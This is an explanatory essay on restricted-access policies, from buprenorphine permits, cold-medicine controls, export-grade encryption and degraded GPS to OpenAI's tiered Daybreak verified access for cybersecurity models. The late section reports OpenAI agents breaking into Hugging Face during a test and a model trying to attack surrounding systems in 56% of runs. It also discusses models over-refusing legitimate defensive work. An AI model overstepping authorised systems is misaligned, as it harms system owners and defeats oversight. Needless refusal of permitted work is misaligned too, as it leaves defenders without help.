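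The number of clinicians prescribing buprenorphine rose by about 27% in a year. By December 2023 it was more than 53,600, up 11,500 from a year earlier, according to the University of Michigan's *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication*. The number of patients, which had been between 810,000 and 830,000 a month in 2022, changed little.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *More Reforms Needed to Boost Buprenorphine Uptake* (2025) describes research in which the number of prescribers grew steadily until December 2024, particularly among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The number of patients had been growing before the permit was abolished, but it stalled afterwards and fell for some months. This Week in Addiction Medicine (2025), summarising a study in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, reports that the average prescriber had fewer patients after the change.

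A national total cannot show whether patient numbers would have fallen without the reform. *Examining the Impact of Eliminating the X Waiver on Buprenorphine Dispensation* addressed this by comparing 63 counties in Pennsylvania. If the permit had been the bottleneck, abolishing it should have helped most in counties where few clinicians held one. The estimated difference between those counties and the others was −0.6%, with a margin of error from −7.5% to 6.2%. That range allows for a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

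*The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* found that emergency physicians were writing about 18 fewer buprenorphine prescriptions each month before the permit was abolished. Afterward, the decline was no longer statistically significant, but prescriptions did not increase. Emergency departments had seemed a promising place for the reform to work because they treat people who have just overdosed and may not have a regular doctor.

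Prescribing records do not show whether the reform led to more deaths involving buprenorphine, which was the fear behind the permit. Earlier evidence gives some reassurance. *Buprenorphine infrequently found in fatal overdose in NYC* (Paone, 2015) reported that the drug seldom turned up in fatal overdoses in New York City, where about 14,000 people had filled nearly 100,000 prescriptions for it in 2013. Because patient numbers barely rose after 2022, the reform is unlikely to have made much more of the drug available to people who might misuse it.

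### The barriers that remained

Abolishing the permit did not remove doctors' other reasons for not prescribing buprenorphine. *Barriers to Buprenorphine Prescribing for Opioid Use Disorder Among Louisiana Family Physicians*, a small pilot survey, found that 48 of 65 family doctors still did not prescribe it for addiction. Of those, 54% were worried about attracting drug users or disruptive patients. Half said they lacked time, half wanted specialists to help with complex cases, and nearly half felt they did not know enough about treating addiction.

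Patients who find a willing doctor must then find a willing pharmacy. *Patient experiences of buprenorphine dispensing from a mobile medical unit* asked 30 people who had previously collected the drug from a pharmacy about their difficulties, and 25 reported at least one, such as delays, a lack of transport, or being too ill from withdrawal to go. Ten lacked the identification they needed to collect their prescription. These patients came from a mobile service designed for people whom ordinary pharmacies serve badly, so their experience is probably worse than average. It still shows that an identity check most adults pass easily can prevent someone whose life is in disorder from getting the drug.

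Payment is another obstacle. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, by 2024 use of the medication was more than 35% lower in states that had not expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, than in states that had. Those states differ in other ways, so insurance may not explain the whole gap. But insurance does not always solve the problem. Recovery Research Institute cites research in which physicians preferred patients who paid cash to those on Medicaid, and McKenna wants to stop insurers from demanding approval before they pay for the drug.

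Fewer than a fifth of Americans with opioid addiction receive any approved medication for it. The 11,500 additional prescribers suggest that the permit had kept some doctors from prescribing, but removing it did not by itself create access. Doctors, pharmacies and insurers could each still turn a patient away, just as cinemas and broadcasters could refuse an NC-17 film that no law prohibited. Two decades of special rules for this one treatment could well have left doctors believing, even after the permit ended, that it was dangerous or somebody else's job, though none of these studies tested that idea.

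### Cold medicine behind the counter

The government restricted buyers of pseudoephedrine directly instead of licensing doctors. Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in common cold medicines, and people can make methamphetamine from it in small home laboratories. Some states began limiting sales in 2004, and the federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 extended controls to the whole country. According to *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, pharmacies had to keep the medicine behind the counter and ask buyers for identification, and nobody could buy more than 9 grams a month. Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription.

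The federal rules on cold medicine relied on quantity. Someone with a cold needs a few packets and someone supplying a laboratory needs far more, so pharmacists did not have to guess what a customer intended. An honest buyer lost some time and privacy but could normally still get the medicine the same day. Quantity is not a similar guide to intent with buprenorphine, since a person treating their own addiction and a person seeking a high may both want a single tablet.

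*Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder* reports that incidents at drug laboratories and methamphetamine use both declined for a few years after the controls took effect. The share of Americans using the drug each year then rose by 195% between 2010 and 2018. Large laboratories in Mexico, unaffected by purchase limits at American pharmacies, had replaced the output of the home laboratories.

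The controls reduced the number of home laboratories, which meant fewer fires and less poisonous waste in American neighbourhoods, and that benefit lasted after imports arrived. But they had no lasting success in keeping methamphetamine from people who wanted it, because users could switch to suppliers who did not ask for identification.

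## Weakened public versions of encryption and satellite navigation

Unlike the controls on cold medicine, which limited how much each buyer could take home, two other American policies limited the quality of the product. In the 1990s, software companies could generally sell only weak encryption abroad, and the Pentagon deliberately added error to the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS). Approved users got the full version and everyone else got a worse one, much as Anthropic now passes flagged requests to a weaker model. The government gave up both restrictions in 2000, when businesses and even other parts of the government were already paying for ways around them.

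### Forty-bit keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. For decades after the Second World War, governments were almost the only buyers, and the United States regulated encryption equipment as a munition. Exporters needed a licence that named the product and the customer, and approval could take months. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how this system came under strain once businesses began connecting their computers. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to speed up approval for products with keys of 40 bits or fewer.

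Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so the number of possible 40-bit keys is

*2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776*

or about 1.1 trillion. An eavesdropper can try them one after another and will, on average, find the right one halfway through. Every extra bit doubles the work. A 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long to find. A 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ times as long, a number with 27 digits. In 1992 a personal computer needed about a month to crack a 40-bit message.

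The rules covered only exports, but they weakened encryption for Americans too. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate versions for foreign markets, but that this was too expensive for many companies. Diffie and Landau add that selling a stronger version at home would have made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it had good reason to sell the weak version everywhere.

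### Breaking the keys

In July 1995 Hal Finney, a programmer, posted a recording of an encrypted web session to a mailing list and challenged readers to decrypt it. He set a second challenge in August, and RSA Data Security set a series of challenges with various key lengths in January 1997. The table draws mainly on Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*.

| Challenge | Key length | Time to find the key | Machines | Share of keys tried |
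|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | 40 bits | 8 days | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | Just over half |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | 31.8 hours | Computers run by about 200 people | 47% |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | 3.5 hours | About 250 workstations | About a third |
| January 1997 | 48 bits | 13 days | Up to 5,000 at once | 58% |
| January 1997 | 56 bits | About 90 days | Up to 14,000 in a day | 52% |

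Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, carried out the 3.5-hour search on idle university computers, which tested 100 billion keys an hour (Goldberg, 1997, *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*). The decrypted message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would take 11 hours, every 56-bit key 82 years, and every 128-bit key about 4 × 10²³ years. The 56-bit search took only three months because thousands of volunteers lent their computers.

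If students and volunteers could do this with borrowed machines, a determined criminal gang could probably do it too. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for the purpose. Two months later, the government relaxed its export rules for 56-bit encryption.

### A certificate that switched on strong encryption

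Banks had an especially good claim to an exception because it was unsafe for customers to move money over a connection that a student could break in an afternoon. In June 1997 the Commerce Department let Microsoft export 128-bit encryption for use with banks. Netscape (1997) announced a similar permission for its browser and server software the same day.

Microsoft's system, Server Gated Crypto, relied on a digital certificate, a file used to verify the identity of a website's server. When a customer connected to a bank, the browser checked whether the bank's server had a special certificate (Microsoft, 1997). If so, the browser switched to 128-bit encryption; if not, the two computers used the strongest encryption they otherwise had in common, generally 40-bit. VeriSign, a certificate issuer, was to supply the special certificates to the banks.

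This was an early form of verified access, but the bank held the credential and its customers did not have to prove anything. This avoided the losses that occur when an age check requires a document from every visitor. It suited banking because legitimate demand came through a fairly small number of institutions that governments already supervised.

The law also required banks to keep transaction records, and banks had a history of giving police access to those records when legally required. The government therefore did not ask banks for key escrow, in which someone stores a copy of each key for investigators, though it was pressing for escrow elsewhere at the time. The bank exception kept eavesdroppers out, while investigators could still get the information from the banks' records.

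A later announcement from Microsoft (1997) reported that by September more than 20 banks planned to use the system, including Wells Fargo and banks in Mexico, Ecuador and New Zealand. In the same announcement, a manager at Nedbank in South Africa welcomed encryption built into the browser because customers would find it easier to use, but mentioned that the bank was already successfully using another 128-bit product. The American export rules had made American software less convenient for Nedbank but had not stopped it from getting strong encryption.

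*Server Gated Cryptography*, a guide hosted by Cambridge's computer laboratory, notes that the export browsers already contained the strong encryption code, disabled by default. Every user had the restricted material, as with the hidden scene on every disc of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, so the restriction depended on no one without permission finding a way to switch it on.

The list of approved organisations soon grew. InternetNews' *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit Certificates* reports that VeriSign won permission to sell certificates to online merchants, health care and insurance organisations, and the overseas subsidiaries of American companies. As commerce moved online, a large share of organisations with a website had a legitimate reason to want strong encryption, and requiring them to apply became harder to justify.

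### Why the encryption rules ended

Foreign companies sold encryption products that American companies could not export. Kehl and colleagues cite a June 1999 count of more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. On average, these products were comparable in quality to American ones. The Economic Strategy Institute had projected in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. That range is too wide to be a very useful estimate, but it helped the industry argue against the controls.

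Software was also difficult to stop at a border. The State Department allowed an engineer, Phil Karn, to export a book containing encryption code but not a floppy disk with the same code. MIT Press published the code of Pretty Good Privacy, a strong email encryption program, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. Another Berkeley student, Daniel Bernstein, won two rulings that the export rules violated free speech, although the appeals court later withdrew its opinion. Open-source software made the problem worse for the government, because if an American operating system left the country without encryption, programmers abroad could add it themselves.

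The government was also a large software customer. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies had little reason to build strong security into products they could not export. Eventually, 258 members of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax the export controls. European governments were also becoming less cooperative after reports that an American surveillance network was intercepting their commercial communications.

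In September 1999 the White House announced that it would remove almost all limits on retail encryption products, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies still had to submit products for technical review, and the government kept stricter controls on sales to foreign governments and on equipment for protecting large communications networks. Diffie and Landau point out that national communications systems were the main target of American interception. The narrower controls covered what the government cared about most, which made it easier to stop weakening everybody's software.

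### The weak modes that stayed behind

Weak encryption stayed in existing software after the rules changed, and many websites could still use it fifteen years later, when researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK in March 2015. CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) explains that some programs accepted export-grade keys even when they had not asked for them. An attacker positioned between a user and a website could therefore make the connection use a weak key, crack it and read the traffic. The keys were up to 512 bits long, but keys of this type need to be much longer than the type in the table to be secure.

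*Attack of the week* (2015), a post on a cryptography blog, reports that 36.7% of 14 million websites with browser-trusted certificates still supported these keys, including the sites of the White House and the NSA. An attack also required a vulnerable browser and access to the connection. Supporting the keys still put at risk people who had never been subject to the export rules, including Americans visiting American websites.

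Two months later, researchers disclosed a related attack called Logjam, which exploited another kind of 512-bit key left over from the 1990s. Website operators could fix both problems fairly easily by disabling support for the old keys. Threatpost later reported that about 1% of servers still supported the weak keys that Logjam exploited.

### The error in the GPS signal

A GPS receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny error in a satellite's clock can make the calculated position wrong.

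The designers of GPS expected the military signal to be accurate to 10 metres and the civilian one to 100 metres. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a review by an American scientific advisory body, recounts that tests showed a much smaller gap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to between 300 and 500 metres. The Pentagon settled on 500 metres, then announced in 1983 that it would allow 100. Under that standard, about 95% of readings should fall within 100 metres of the true position.

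The Pentagon limited the accuracy of civilian GPS with *Selective Availability*, which it switched on in March 1990. This made the satellites' clocks vary slightly from the true time, and the satellites could also broadcast false information about their orbits. Military receivers with the right decryption keys could remove both errors.

The Pentagon turned the error off during the Gulf War and again at the start of operations in Haiti. It had created the restricted tier for operations like these, but American forces did not have enough military receivers to use it, as the National Research Council explains, so the error would have hindered them.

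### How civilians corrected it

The satellites sent the same false information to every civilian receiver in an area, which made the error fairly easy to correct. In differential GPS, a reference station at a precisely known location compares the signals it receives with those it should receive. It broadcasts the difference, and nearby receivers use it to correct their readings. The station has to send new corrections often because the clock error keeps changing.

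This method also removes much of the error caused by the atmosphere and imperfect satellite data, so a civilian with a differential receiver could get a more accurate position than someone using the ordinary GPS signal with no deliberate error. By 1995, commercial services offered accuracy of about a metre in most populated parts of the world.

US government agencies were also paying to build systems that would remove the error another part of the government was adding to the signal. The Federal Aviation Administration, the Coast Guard and the Army Corps of Engineers planned to cover the whole country between them.

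In the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000), a transport official put his department's spending on correction systems at $100 million to $120 million that year. Selective Availability accounted for only part of this. The department planned to keep the systems after the deliberate error was removed, because aircraft need greater accuracy than basic GPS can provide and pilots need a warning when a signal is faulty. But many less demanding users would not have needed corrections without Selective Availability.

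The Pentagon argued that the error still gave American forces an advantage. An enemy would be more likely to use the uncorrected civilian signal than to set up differential GPS, which took more effort and skill. If an enemy did use correction stations, American forces could find and destroy them or jam their broadcasts.

The National Research Council's committee doubted this. Reference stations were small and cheap, and a team could install one in less than an hour. The stations would be hard to find if they broadcast at low power or in short bursts. The committee thought that anyone sophisticated enough to use GPS-guided weapons could also use differential GPS, or Russia's satellite system, which had no deliberate error. An accuracy of 100 metres was already good enough for an attack meant to terrorise a city.

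Both sides were predicting what future enemies would do. The committee accepted that the plain civilian signal was the more immediate concern, but judged that continued reliance on Selective Availability would ["ultimately fail"](#).

The National Research Council expected that the error would soon be essentially useless against precision attacks. Its committee recommended setting the error to zero immediately and jamming the civilian signal in wartime where the enemy was operating.

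### Switching it off

President Clinton ended Selective Availability five years later, and the satellites stopped adding the error just after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, a government fact sheet, predicted that accuracy would improve from 100 metres to 20. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports measurements from a station in Erlanger, Kentucky. The table compares these measurements with the accuracy of the Coast Guard's differential service, which is taken from another government page, *Selective Availability*.

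| Measure | With the error | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Official prediction for civilian users | Within 100 m | Within 20 m |
| Radius containing 95% of readings at Erlanger | 45.0 m | 6.3 m |
| Coast Guard differential GPS | 1–3 m | 1–3 m |

The Erlanger station used a receiver that could correct for the atmosphere, so an ordinary handheld device would have been somewhat less accurate. Even so, removing the error let a user in a football stadium tell which yard line they were standing on, rather than only whether they were on the field or in the stands.

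Arthur Money, the assistant defence secretary, told reporters that the Pentagon had waited to end Selective Availability until it could deny GPS to an enemy in a particular region. It completed the decisive test in early 2000. The best argument for Selective Availability is that it gave the Pentagon some protection while it developed this more precise tool. Money would not explain how regional denial worked, and the briefing did not establish how much protection the deliberate error had provided.

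Although the government never brought the error back, it initially kept the ability to do so, which discouraged reliance on GPS. Lopez reported in 1995 that a study commissioned by Congress had found that Selective Availability made foreign governments reluctant to rely on the system. Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007) reports that a NASA official was still describing the same distrust seven years after the switch-off. In September 2007, the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature.

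### What the restrictions bought, and who paid for the substitutes

Supporters of the encryption export rules wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad so that American agencies could keep reading foreign communications. Diffie and Landau, who favoured loosening the rules further, still judge that export controls prevented widespread encryption for forty of their fifty years. But few businesses wanted encryption for most of that time, and the policy began to fail when they did.

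It is less clear that the 40-bit limit itself helped the agencies much. Interception equipment has to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second, which is too little time to search for a key. Diffie and Landau argue that 40-bit encryption would have seriously obstructed this sorting even if only a few per cent of the world's messages had used it. The agencies probably gained more from people who used no encryption than from people who used a weak version.

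The public cannot check what the agencies learned, because the results are secret. The National Research Council's panel on encryption policy included many former officials, and 13 of its 16 members had security clearances. In 1996 the panel concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and it recommended looser export controls. Its conclusion carries more weight than the Economic Strategy Institute's claim that the controls had no discernible effect on national security, because outsiders were poorly placed to judge that effect.

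Both weakened versions worked only while people could not get a good substitute, and legitimate users paid for the substitutes. Surveyors, oil companies and other civilian users supported a worldwide market in GPS corrections, which a few hostile armies would not have supported alone, and an army could then subscribe to the same services. Foreign banks and merchants likewise gave encryption companies outside the United States a market, and criminals could buy or download those companies' products. Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, complained to Congress that criminals and rogue governments had the strongest encryption while law-abiding people still lacked it in mass-market products.

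A restriction like this should last longer if few people have a legitimate need for the full version, or if a substitute is hard to build even when those people would pay for it. Giving legitimate users early access could also help, because anyone trying to build a substitute would lose their best customers. The United States made its exception for banks five years after the 40-bit deal, and by then Nedbank had already found another supplier.

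## OpenAI's verified access for cybersecurity

OpenAI began adding safeguards against hacking in 2025, and in February 2026 it began letting verified security workers bypass some of them. The programme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Companies can apply for both, but individual researchers can apply only for Blue, which does not loosen the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models.

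### Why "I'm authorised" does not work

People who defend computers have to discuss attacks, so their questions often look like an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt therefore had a legitimate purpose. The answers came from three models released in 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3.

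The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude refused most often (19.5%) and Llama least (6.6%). The refusal rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for system hardening (closing a computer's weak points before an attack). No model refused to help with reading logs. These rates count evasive and uselessly vague answers as refusals, so flat refusals were less common.

The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Predictions of refusal based on attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation scored only 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while predictions based on a numerical summary of each prompt's whole meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have refused prompts that broadly resembled harmful requests, not just those with particular words, and much defensive work resembles such requests.

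Some students told the models that they were on the defending team or taking part in an approved competition. The models refused 21.8% of those prompts, compared with 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned their authority mainly when asking for something risky, so the researchers also reworded the prompts to leave it out. The refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The models refused 50% of prompts that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authority, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

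Suspicion was partly justified, because people attempting jailbreaks often make the same claim. A credential is useful only if honest people can get it much more easily than dishonest ones, and anyone can type a sentence. The claim should therefore have little effect on a model's response, but these models appear to have treated it as evidence against the students.

All three models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current assistants refuse. But newer models can't verify a claim that a user types either.

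### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched the programme on 5 February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer blocks on their security work, and OpenAI invited a few organisations to use more permissive models. OpenAI still prohibited everyone from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission. It expected other companies' models, including open-weight ones, to have similar abilities soon and wanted defenders to get a head start.

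In April 2026, OpenAI added more tiers, which it described in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*. The highest tier came with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyze compiled software without its source code. Some of OpenAI's security partners had found that earlier models refused dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

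GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the levels of access using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A user asked for an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to do that and tested it on the practice server.

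OpenAI introduced Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products, in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). On 10 August it reorganised verified access into Daybreak Blue, which loosened the safeguards on general models, and Daybreak Red, which gave access to the specialised Cyber models.

Blue removed the external cybersecurity filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading general model that summer, but left the model's own training unchanged. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) compares the two on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login or gaining greater control of a computer.

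| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, Blue made almost no difference. OpenAI chose the requests to test what Red adds, so the results do not measure how much Blue helps with ordinary defence. In one example, a user asked for a Mac program to get past the computer's password store and decrypt Chrome's saved cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A thief could use the program too, so the check on who gets Red has to be reliable.

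### What each tier requires

The table combines OpenAI's help page from the end of November 2026 with its earlier descriptions of the safeguards.

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Adults, companies and governments | Businesses and other large organisations |
| What OpenAI checks | Nothing beyond an ordinary account | A person's identity and account security, or an organisation's security work and plans | The organisation's security work, plans and trustworthiness |
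| Work it is meant for | Reviewing code, fixing flaws, planning defences | Analysing malware, investigating break-ins, checking that repairs work | Authorised attacks on systems and advanced research into flaws |
| What stays blocked | Most requests for working exploits | Advanced attack techniques and attacks on live systems | Unauthorised work and some requests that look too risky or ambiguous |

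To get verified access, individuals need a paid plan, proof of identity and a hardware security key, which is a small device that confirms a login. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because OpenAI wants one that nobody can copy off the device. The key requirement makes it hard for a thief to use a verified account with only a stolen password, but it does less to stop a verified person from willingly running a stranger's request.

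The checks can also wrongly reject honest applicants. OpenAI warns that its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain why it failed. Some applicants can try again, but others have no way to challenge the decision, whereas film companies could take a disputed rating to an appeals board. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

Organisations with Red approval need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model OpenAI released in November. Those that connect their own software to it must also give OpenAI the internet addresses their requests will come from. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and build working exploits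 for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

### What a lone researcher can use

Passing the check for Blue loosens the safeguards on only some models. "Reduced" in the table means the model refuses less security work. A name such as Sol or Astra identifies an OpenAI model within a generation, and the number before the name shows the generation.

| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
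| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

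A researcher who joined Blue in August got reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then among the best models for security work. By the end of November, the same researcher could get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on any GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2 model. They had to choose between GPT-6 Sol, which would refuse less of their work, and the newer models, which they would probably rather use but which had the same safeguards for them as for the public.

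OpenAI had a serious reason to be stricter with Astra, which *Path to Astra* (2026) describes as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the earlier cost model, the acceptable share of malicious users in a tier fell from about 30% to 0.3% when the possible harm rose a hundredfold. An identity check good enough for GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore be much too weak for Astra.

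The exception in the table shows that OpenAI accepts working for an approved organisation as stronger evidence. Blue users can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models if they work inside an organisation approved for Red. A person can therefore get more access by joining an approved employer, with no change in skills or intentions. This is a reasonable signal because an employer can supervise staff and has a reputation to lose, but it gives no information about the skill or honesty of people who work alone.

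In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals. By the end of November, according to its help page, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had access as an exception. OpenAI is working on reducing refusals for Astra under Blue, and Shao reports that the company is widening early tests to more organisations and individual researchers. Individual researchers may therefore catch up on Astra, but they could fall behind again whenever a more dangerous model appears.

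### Off by default, and closed to customers

Approval has no effect until someone turns Daybreak on. In an organisation, an administrator first enables it for particular staff or projects. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the setting is off by default, so the user must then switch it on before making a request. Companies whose software sends requests directly to OpenAI choose the access level in the request. A verified engineer can therefore keep the ordinary safeguards when asking for help with a spreadsheet, and a program left running does not get extra access by accident.

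Customers may not resell Daybreak, build it into their products or share it with outsiders. Without this rule, one verified company could give thousands of unverified people its level of access through a chat window on its website. A security consultancy may use Daybreak to test a client's network if the client has explicitly authorised the test, but may not give the client access to the model. OpenAI runs a separate partner programme for customer-facing products.

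In June, OpenAI told companies that also served customers to keep a separate account for internal security work. They can now use an existing account and enable Daybreak only for its internal projects, which should make the rule easier for a small software company to follow.

Verifying a user does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-sharing site Hugging Face during a security test. The company later built a test in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the very hard tasks they were given. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test without its usual safeguards against cyber misuse, so the 56% figure does not estimate how often this happens in normal use. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the models on which Blue reduces refusals, and an honest user could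 give it a task that triggers this behaviour. OpenAI advises customers to isolate such work from sensitive systems and the open internet. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the systems a user has authorised.

### Judging the person or the request

Daybreak is a form of *differential access*, the strategy that *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes for cybersecurity. AI companies would decide who gets powerful capabilities, and how early, so that defenders gain more from them than attackers. The paper's options range from actively promoting access to denying it by default, but even the strictest option tries to leave defenders with an advantage. Defenders need early access because, after finding a flaw, they must repair it and install the repair on every affected computer,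 while an attacker needs only one unrepaired computer.

Under the content-based framework described earlier, refusals would depend only on the request. Users would not have to submit identity documents, and a student in a region without Daybreak would get the same answer as an engineer at a bank. An attacker would gain nothing by stealing a verified account.

Better judgement of content would fix much of what Campbell and colleagues found, with no need to verify users. Advice on fixing a server's weak points mostly helps the person who runs it, so an assistant should give it to almost everyone. The 2024 models refused because they judged content badly, so making a student prove their identity before getting that advice would be a poor remedy. OpenAI's standard tier already covers reviewing code, fixing flaws and planning defences.

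The content of the request to run the React exploit on a live website is less helpful, because it does not show who owns the site. Even the content-based framework leaves room for verification in cases like this.

OpenAI judges the content of a request first, then gives verified users more access for some kinds of work. Even a verified user can be refused if a request looks abusive. Combining the two approaches seems better than relying on either alone, as long as OpenAI doesn't use verification as an excuse to leave bad refusals in the standard tier. It should reserve identity checks for requests that are still dangerous after a competent reading.

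### Gatekeeping, privacy and small firms

A company that controls a powerful defensive tool can influence who is able to defend themselves. In April, OpenAI responded to this concern by promising clear, objective criteria for access and more automated checks. Fouad Matin, who works on safety and cybersecurity at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Axios contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's decision to give about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model.

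The reply suited the original identity check better than it suits Red. OpenAI now also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion that is hard to measure objectively and probably favours well-known firms. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI first gave a small group full access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities, the company said the group included the US government but declined to name the organisations. There may be security reasons for that, but outsiders cannot tell whether the choices were fair. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's safety framework covers what a model can do, not who gets access to it.

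A dispute over privacy began in late October. Daybreak users with personal accounts had to turn on extra account security, which automatically stopped OpenAI from training on their conversations. OpenAI then told them by email that it would use Blue sessions to improve its models from 29 November, even if their training setting was off. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*, reports that business customers were exempt and that OpenAI added an opt-out only after criticism. Some researchers feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them.

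Matin told Johnson that users could still opt out of training, and that the email had concerned data needed to prevent abuse. But the email had mentioned a broader purpose, improving OpenAI's models generally. Some monitoring is hard to avoid in a tier with weaker safeguards. But security researchers may be entering details of unfixed flaws, so they need to know who can read those details and why. Researchers working alone had the least protection under the plan OpenAI first announced.

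Small organisations may struggle with the cost as well as the application. In February, OpenAI offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help for people protecting essential services. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) mentions open-source security teams and vulnerability researchers, as well as large companies, among the early participants.

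Subsidies could help a hospital or a town water company that qualifies but can't afford the models. They don't help a freelancer who can't apply for Red, and buying a larger contract doesn't guarantee approval either. OpenAI may help small defenders more by repairing widely used software itself, since fixing a flaw in Firefox, for example, protects even people who have never heard of Daybreak.

### Enrolment, refusals and misuse

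OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people have applied for Daybreak, how many it has approved, or how many verified users it has caught misusing the models. In April it planned to expand the programme to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams. The most permissive models reached far fewer customers. In June, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). CyberMaterial put the number of partners with access at about 30.

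The completion rates from August are the clearest published evidence on refusals, but they come from OpenAI's own test requests. They do not show how often verified users are refused in daily work, whether Blue saves a typical defender much time, or how many honest people gave up on the application. A useful report would give the number of applicants at each stage, the share of approved users' security requests that still fail, and the number of accounts closed for misuse.

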